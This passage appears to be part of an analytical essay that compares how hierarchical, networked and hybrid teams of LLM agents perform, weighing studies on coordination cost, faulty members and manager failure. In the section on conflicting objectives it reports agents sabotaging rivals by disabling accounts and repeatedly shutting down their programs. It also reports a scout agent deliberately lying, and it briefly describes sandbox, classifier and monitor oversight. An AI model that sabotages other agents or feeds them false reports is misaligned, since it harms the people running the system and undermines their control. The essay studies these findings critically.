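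The records of individual runs suggest why. A question about a merger divides into news and regulation, company filings, and effects on operations, which three agents can research at the same time. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, by contrast, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and then crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one worker to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were already readily available, and only the third worker's task was necessary.

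### What coordination costs

The experiment does not support the prediction that networks communicate more than hierarchies. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns per task on average and sent 0.39 messages per turn, while decentralised teams took 26.1 turns and sent 0.41. Multiplying these figures gives about 10.8 messages per task for centralised teams and 10.7 for decentralised ones.

But a team of three is too small for a fair test. An orchestrator with three workers has three pairs of agents to keep in contact, the same number as three agents that all talk to one another. With nine workers, the orchestrator has nine pairs, while nine agents that all talk to one another have 36. Kim and colleagues also tested teams of up to nine with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised team peaked at a smaller size, and the centralised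 team gained little beyond five agents.

The hybrid design did worse than the theory suggests it should. According to *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, hybrids combine the global coordination of a hierarchy with the local adaptability and resilience of a decentralised system. Averaged over all six benchmarks, however, the hybrid completed 45.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than the centralised team (46.3%), the single agent (46.6%) and the decentralised team (47.7%). It also took the most turns, 44.3 per task. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid, compared with 1.8% in the centralised design and 3.2% in the decentralised one.

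All these comparisons depend on how much computation each design could use. Kim and colleagues report that they gave every design the same budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, but their other figures don't fit this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, whereas three debaters could take 27 (3 × 3 × 3) and three workers under an orchestrator could take 45 (5 × 3 × 3). Dividing each design's success rate by its reported number of successes per thousand tokens implies that decentralised teams used 2.9 times as many tokens as the single agent, centralised teams 3.1 times and hybrids 4.8 times.

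If the teams did have more computation available, that may explain some of their advantage on the finance questions, and their losses in Minecraft would count more strongly against them. The comparison between centralised and decentralised teams is least affected, because their implied use of computation is almost the same.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The average success rates imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and centralised teams 1.01 times as often. An orchestrator that checks its workers' results is still useful, but much less so than the 17.2 and 4.4 figures suggest.

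### Do stronger models need teams?

Kim and colleagues conclude that a team stops helping once one agent can complete about 45% of the tasks alone, and they call this their most robust finding. The statistical support is weaker than they state. Their model has one term for a single agent's performance and another for the interaction between that performance and the number of agents. Only the interaction can show that a team adds less when the single agent is good. When the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark, the first term remains significant (p = 0.004) but the interaction does not (p = 0.105). The paper cites the result for the first term as confirmation. Better evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the 45% rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

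They also used the statistical model to choose a design for tasks they had not used to fit it. It picked the best design in 87% of cases drawn from the same benchmarks and AI models. For three newer AI models on BrowseComp-Plus, it picked the hybrid each time, but the hybrid was never the best design.

| Model | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
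| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 35% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 36% | 40% |

The centralised team did better with one Gemini model and the decentralised team with the other, although both models have the same score on a general index of capability. Both models are now several generations old. A rule about which form is best will therefore probably need retesting with each new model.

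### When a member is faulty

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested what happens when one member of a team makes mistakes. It inserted errors into agents' responses in six systems, on four kinds of task. The systems had three kinds of structure: a chain (A→B→C), a line with messages in both directions (A↔B↔C), and one that the study calls hierarchical (A→(B↔C)). Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical structure, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two.

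This finding may not count against the claim that hierarchies are fragile, because "hierarchical" here describes a pattern of messages. The arrows don't show whether A can give B a task or whether B is also answerable for the whole result, so the structure might not be a hierarchy in LAO. Unlike in the chain, B and C can also correct each other, which could explain the structure's resilience without reference to A's authority.

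The structural measures of Grossi and colleagues also do not fully predict the result. If A sends messages to both B and C, the hierarchical structure and the two-way line each have four of the six possible links, so they have the same completeness and economy. However, one lost much less performance than the other.

The study then added two safeguards. One let every agent challenge the others' outputs, and the other added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. The safeguards corrected up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. Together with the first result, this supports the case for control links.

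The theory's prediction is specifically about the failure of a manager. Kim and colleagues come closest to testing it. They gave some centralised teams a weak orchestrator with strong workers, and others a strong orchestrator with weak workers. The table shows how many percentage points these teams lost on BrowseComp-Plus compared with a team made up entirely of the stronger model.

| Models | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong orchestrator, weak workers |
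|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 13 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 14 | 19 |

A weak manager did slightly less harm than weak workers in each family. But the first column replaces one agent and the second replaces three, so the manager may still matter more than any single worker. A caption in the paper also gives a lower score for the all-Sonnet 4.5 team, which would turn its loss of 1 point into a gain of 10. A weak manager still hands out tasks, whereas one that stops working leaves its subordinates with nothing to do. None of these experiments removed a manager during a task.

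How well a manager copes with faulty subordinates also depends on the model. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions. As the rate of lying rose, the agent's accuracy fell to 62% with the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% with Claude Mythos 5. The logic of Grossi and colleagues can't describe this problem because it excludes false reports.

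A standard argument for adding a second manager, that it can take over if the first fails, holds only if the two don't fail in the same way. The same research suggests that two managers running on the same model with similar instructions may offer little more protection than one. When 30 copies of one model started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. In another run, agents competing for limited bandwidth sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

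### Teams without a manager

Since 2025, experiments have also tested larger groups in which every agent has the whole objective. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents no roles and let them communicate through a shared directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately, and larger teams had a larger advantage. Four communicating agents also wrote a 1,957-byte program for recognising handwritten digits. The best program by a single agent was 3,160 bytes, and the best by a human was 2,461.

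These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose decentralised teams gained little on most benchmarks. The tasks may explain part of the difference. On the digit task, any agent can measure a program's size and accuracy, so it can recognise another agent's breakthrough and build on it. Park and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress or when computation is limited.

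The two studies also treat separate agents differently. Park and colleagues kept the best of the separate attempts, which is a demanding standard for a team to beat. The other study joined all the answers from each independent team without selecting among them, so those teams' poor results are weak evidence about independent work in general. Park and colleagues therefore provide the stronger evidence that communication itself helps. But their agents can't delegate, so they don't form a network under the repaired definition.

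A group that Anthropic assembled to find security flaws is nearer to one. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions and a shared forum, had them examine 15 open-source programs, and asked them to review one another's findings. If an agent can ask another for a review, it has the kind of link that LAO requires. A separate agent made the final decision on each finding.

With Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. Separate agents, each searching an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. However, roughly half of the group's findings were outside the parts assigned to the separate agents, and within those parts the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to decide where to look, which fits the claim that networks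 adapt. The separate agents could presumably have gained much of this advantage if someone had assigned them better places to search.

Agents that can communicate don't always share the facts that matter. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew something that the others did not. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running on other models in 17% to 36%. In experiments with people, group members have likewise failed to mention the decisive facts, or failed to insist on them once the others agreed.

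### Telling a group that it has a boss

Most of these studies change several things at once when they move from one form to another. In another of its experiments, Anthropic changed little more than the instructions about who directs whom. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a web-based fantasy game. In the first version, Anthropic told the agents to form teams and work together. In the second, it specified which teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In the third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent. Every version had the same forum and shared store of code.

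The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. This is weak evidence that form doesn't matter, because if every group fails, we can't tell whether one was better organised. It is also unclear whether the third version created a hierarchy. Its agents took assignments from the chief executive, but they may all have remained in charge of producing the game.

The choice of model, by contrast, strongly affected how the groups worked. With 80 agents, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code and Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876, but the groups incorporated few of them because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Depending on the model, an instruction to cooperate can therefore lead agents to divide up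 shared work, work separately or produce changes that mostly go unused.

An organisation's form may matter more when its agents' objectives conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. No agent had authority over all three, so the group lacked the common superior that Friedell's semilattice requires. The agents sabotaged one another's work, for instance by disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down a rival's programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, whereas 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents asked a human to intervene, which supplied the missing superior. The experiment didn't include a version with a manager from the start, which would show how much of the trouble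 a hierarchy prevents.

### One lead and 999 helpers

The largest hierarchy among these examples is a team of a thousand agents that Anthropic set up to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the team, which ran on an early version of that model. The instructions made one agent the lead, with the job of splitting the problem into parts and assigning them. The other 999 were helpers, instructed to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear. The team received 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem, along with 47 smaller results that an earlier project had already proved, and finished in 28.7 hours.

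Formally, this is a flat hierarchy, provided that only the lead was in charge of the theorem. But the agents also used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. When a helper claims a task, the helper initiates the arrangement rather than the lead, as in the market form of coordination that Dignum and Dignum described in 2005. The database also let agents share information without going through the lead, which probably couldn't have managed 999 separate conversations.

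Supervision came mostly from outside the chain of command. Each helper worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file change before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed all actions afterwards. A grader checked each proof the agents submitted. Unlike the controllers in Grossi and colleagues' logic, the grader didn't need a record of who had assigned a task to whom, because that doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. The software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining and encouraged it to keep going, a sensible precaution if a whole team depends on one agent.

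The earlier project allows a rough comparison. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the project took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Zhang and colleagues, a researcher directed dozens of agents on a platform where any agent could split a statement into smaller ones for others to prove. Apart from the researcher's role, this arrangement is closer to a network. The later team used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

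We can't attribute this to the hierarchy, because the later team also had a newer model, more agents, different tools and the 47 results. The run does show that one lead can be enough for a thousand agents when the work divides into parts and a computer can check each part. The preparations also exposed a limit on resources, which LAO can't represent. On a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

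A team of agents can also manage a large programming job without constant direction from a human. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini gave 16 agents the joint objective of writing a compiler. They wrote 100,000 lines of code for $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. The project had no differently organised team for comparison, so it doesn't show which form of organisation suits such work.

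### How often is the specification to blame?

If vague roles cause most failures, a formal specification could prevent them. *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of failed runs and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: problems with system specification and design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checks on results. Specification and design problems accounted for a little over two-fifths of the failures.

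This share includes failures in which agents repeat steps, lose track of the conversation or don't know when to stop, so it is weaker evidence that developers specify roles badly than people sometimes suggest. Agents disobeyed the specification of their task in about a tenth of all failures, and the specification of their role in only about 1%. More precise specifications might not have prevented even these failures, because the agents departed from the instructions they had. Better definitions of when a task is finished look more promising than better definitions of roles.

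The share of failures that involve each fault also can't show what makes a team fail, because the same faults may be common in runs that succeed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent classification, has the same limitation because it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. It does allow one run to have several faults, which is more realistic than looking for a single cause.

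Different forms of organisation seem to fail in different ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three examples from teams of agents estimating probabilities. When the agents criticised one another's answers, a correct minority view disappeared under pressure to agree. When they worked in sequence, the later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. When they sought a consensus, they settled near the midpoint of their estimates. The study suggests that a designer could predict the likely kind of failure from the specification alone, but it has only one example of each kind, so this is still a hypothesis to be tested.

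### Separating objectives from links

None of these experiments varies who is in charge of the overall objective independently of who can delegate, although LAO's definitions depend on both. A researcher could vary the two separately by comparing four versions of one team.

| | Only the lead can delegate | Every agent can delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the lead is in charge of the overall objective** | hierarchy | neither |
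| **Every agent is in charge of the overall objective** | neither | network |

All four versions would need the same model, number of tokens, opportunities to send messages and checks on results. The researcher could then remove the lead halfway through some runs and change the task halfway through others.

The two mixed versions are the most informative. In the first, only the lead could delegate but every agent would be in charge of the objective, so after losing the lead, the remaining agents would still have a reason to finish the work but no authority to divide it up. In the second, every agent could delegate but only the lead would be in charge of the objective, so the remaining agents would have the authority but no responsibility for the whole. If the first team recovered and the second did not, hierarchies would be weak because of how they assign objectives, and a designer could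 correct this without letting more agents delegate. The researcher would also have to check who actually handed out work in each run, since Anthropic's game-building groups behaved much the same whether or not their instructions named a chief executive.
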